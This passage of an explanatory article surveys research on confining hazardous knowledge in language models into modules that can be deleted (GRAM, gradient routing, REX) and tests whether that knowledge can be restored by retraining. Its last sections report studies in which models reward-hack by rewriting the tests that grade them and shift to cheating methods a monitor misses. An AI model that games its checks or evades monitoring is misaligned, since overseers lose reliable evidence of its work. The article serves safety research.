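The team simulated an attacker by retraining the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, going over them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The attack was fairly modest, using only 1.3% as much text as the original data on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect a much larger attack to partly restore the ability even in a filtered model.

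Virology performance stayed the same when all four modules were on, although the model had never trained with all four on together. The modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate model for each. Multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 gave partial access to its subject without changing general performance.

Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then trains a separate LoRA adapter on each restricted subject. This matched GRAM on the main tests with the same training compute, so the separation doesn't depend on GRAM's particular procedure. LoRA did worse when several adapters were on at once or when labels were missing. The researchers note that their small amounts of restricted data favoured LoRA, which may lack the capacity to learn from more.

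### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The third setting, which Anthropic presents as the most realistic, used the same mix of data as the second and repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with larger models trained on more text. The reported configuration kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and its performance on the removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's as the models grew.

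This trend is encouraging, but it is measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The larger models also resisted retraining better, partly because the attack used half a million tokens regardless of model size. That was about a fifth of the smallest model's original training text on a subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's.

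The results also depend on engineering details. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, changing how the program combined updates from different kinds of text raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. In the scaling experiment, only the 5-billion-parameter GRAM run included this change, which probably explains why it did unexpectedly well on virology. The team also trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

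Five billion parameters is far below the size of a frontier model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. All the tests measured how well models predict text, so they don't show whether removing a module would stop the model from helping with an actual attack. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

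### Missing labels, from gradient routing to GRAM

GRAM needs text labelled by subject, and nobody can label a web-sized collection perfectly. Coping with missing labels has been a main attraction of this approach since Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the underlying idea. They multiplied the training signal by a mask that depends on the text:

signal used = mask × ordinary training signal

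A mask of 0 stops part of the network from learning from a given text, and a mask of 1 lets it learn normally. In a 28-million-parameter story model, learning from stories about trees and forests was directed into extra neurons, which were then deleted. When some of these stories had no label, this removed more of the model's knowledge of them than filtering did, but it also harmed performance on other stories more.

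In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons at first worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text even more than on virology, so the researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of general training. They then retrained it on two virology examples. After this, its prediction error was 0.18 above the original on virology and 0.03 above on ordinary text. The increase on virology was still 0.17 when the 20 routed items were excluded, so the neurons had learned more about the subject than those items alone.

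Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a module predicts virology well, unlabelled virology text leaves little error for the general weights to learn from. Security vectors use the same principle.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge still leaks into the rest of the model. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine the Spanish to a part they could delete. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model kept about as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. That leak is less than 1%, and larger models leaked less. The method also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, but reduced training efficiency by 5–6%. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for a strictly filtered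 model, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with half the labels missing. GRAM's ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM's performance on general text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). This is the strongest result in GRAM's favour, but the team deleted the labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes, such as missing virology whenever it appears in a patent. We don't yet know whether absorption would work with mistakes of that kind.

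Labelling text by where it came from avoids having to judge its subject. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000 in each layer. Switching off an article's neurons mostly removed the facts found only there and preserved facts that other articles shared. After they switched off the neurons for the Harry Potter books in another model, that model relearned the text no faster than one trained without the books. The method suits copyright or privacy requests better than dangerous subjects, since information about a pathogen may be spread over thousands of sources. Ghosal and colleagues also leave open how to handle a removal request that doesn't match a source defined before training.

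After knowledge is removed from a model, someone can still supply it in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues did not test this but expect GRAM to be vulnerable, because models trained on filtered data are.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

A company can't apply GRAM to a model it has already trained, because the separation has to develop during training. The LoRA alternative also needs a base model trained on filtered data. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to relax this requirement with a method called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token.

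REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that dangerous text uses most relative to ordinary text. During further training, dangerous text updates only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the right group. The developer then deletes the new experts and runs a light unlearning step on the remaining model.

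In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology was 80.8% with the new experts attached and 32.4% without them. Guessing would give 25%. Deleting the experts lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.9 points. The whole procedure lowered it by 5.2 points, from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2%.

Some of this is suppression rather than removal. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the hazardous-biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The unlearning step lowered it further, to 29.6%.

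In their durability test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with its removable experts attached and took them out afterwards. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, REX's score on Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best rival's rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. This is good evidence that a company can continue training and still remove the knowledge before release, but the test did not cover what happens when an outsider fine-tunes the released version. The result is still relevant to GRAM, because Roland and colleagues did not test whether their separation survives the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

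### Knowledge and dispositions

Virology has its own vocabulary and literature, which makes it a good candidate for a module. Deception and cruelty, by contrast, are tendencies to use knowledge in a certain way. Novels, histories and court reports all describe lying, and a model needs to understand lies to summarise a trial or warn someone about fraud. If all such text were confined to a module, switching it off could remove a lot of useful understanding, and the model might still mislead people by combining ordinary abilities.

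This argument is an inference, because Roland and colleagues tested only areas of knowledge, and none of these papers tried to remove deception or cruelty. Cloud and colleagues did name "the capacity for deception" as something they hoped developers could control, but their test of behaviour was much simpler. A small agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost on a five-by-five grid. Routing gave each destination its own module, and the researchers could then steer the agent to the diamond even when most training episodes had no label.

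*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that routing can also work on unwanted behaviour. The team studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. An automatic monitor caught one way of cheating and missed the others. When the team penalised the detected cheating, the model switched to an undetected method and cheated on about 26% of attempts.

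Their alternative, GRAFT, freezes the original weights and adds two adapters, one permanent and one removable. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the removable adapter, and all other attempts update both. The team also trains the model on separate programming problems with only the permanent adapter on. With both adapters in place, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. After the team deleted the removable one, the model almost never cheated, and its rate of solving puzzles honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When the team trained without routing flagged attempts to a single adapter, deleting an adapter still left the cheating rate at about 22%.

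In a supervised experiment on Qwen3-32B, half the training examples contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had a label. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest examples each cheated on about 30%. So GRAFT seems to have weakened a tendency the model already had, although the team trained each version only once. Without the instruction, most methods rarely led to cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

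GRAFT shows that routing isn't limited to knowledge or to pretraining. But cheating on a coding test leaves evidence that a monitor can often find. Ward and colleagues warn that their method fails when what the removable adapter learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating. This is likely to be a bigger problem for deception, because a monitor will tend to catch the clumsy examples.
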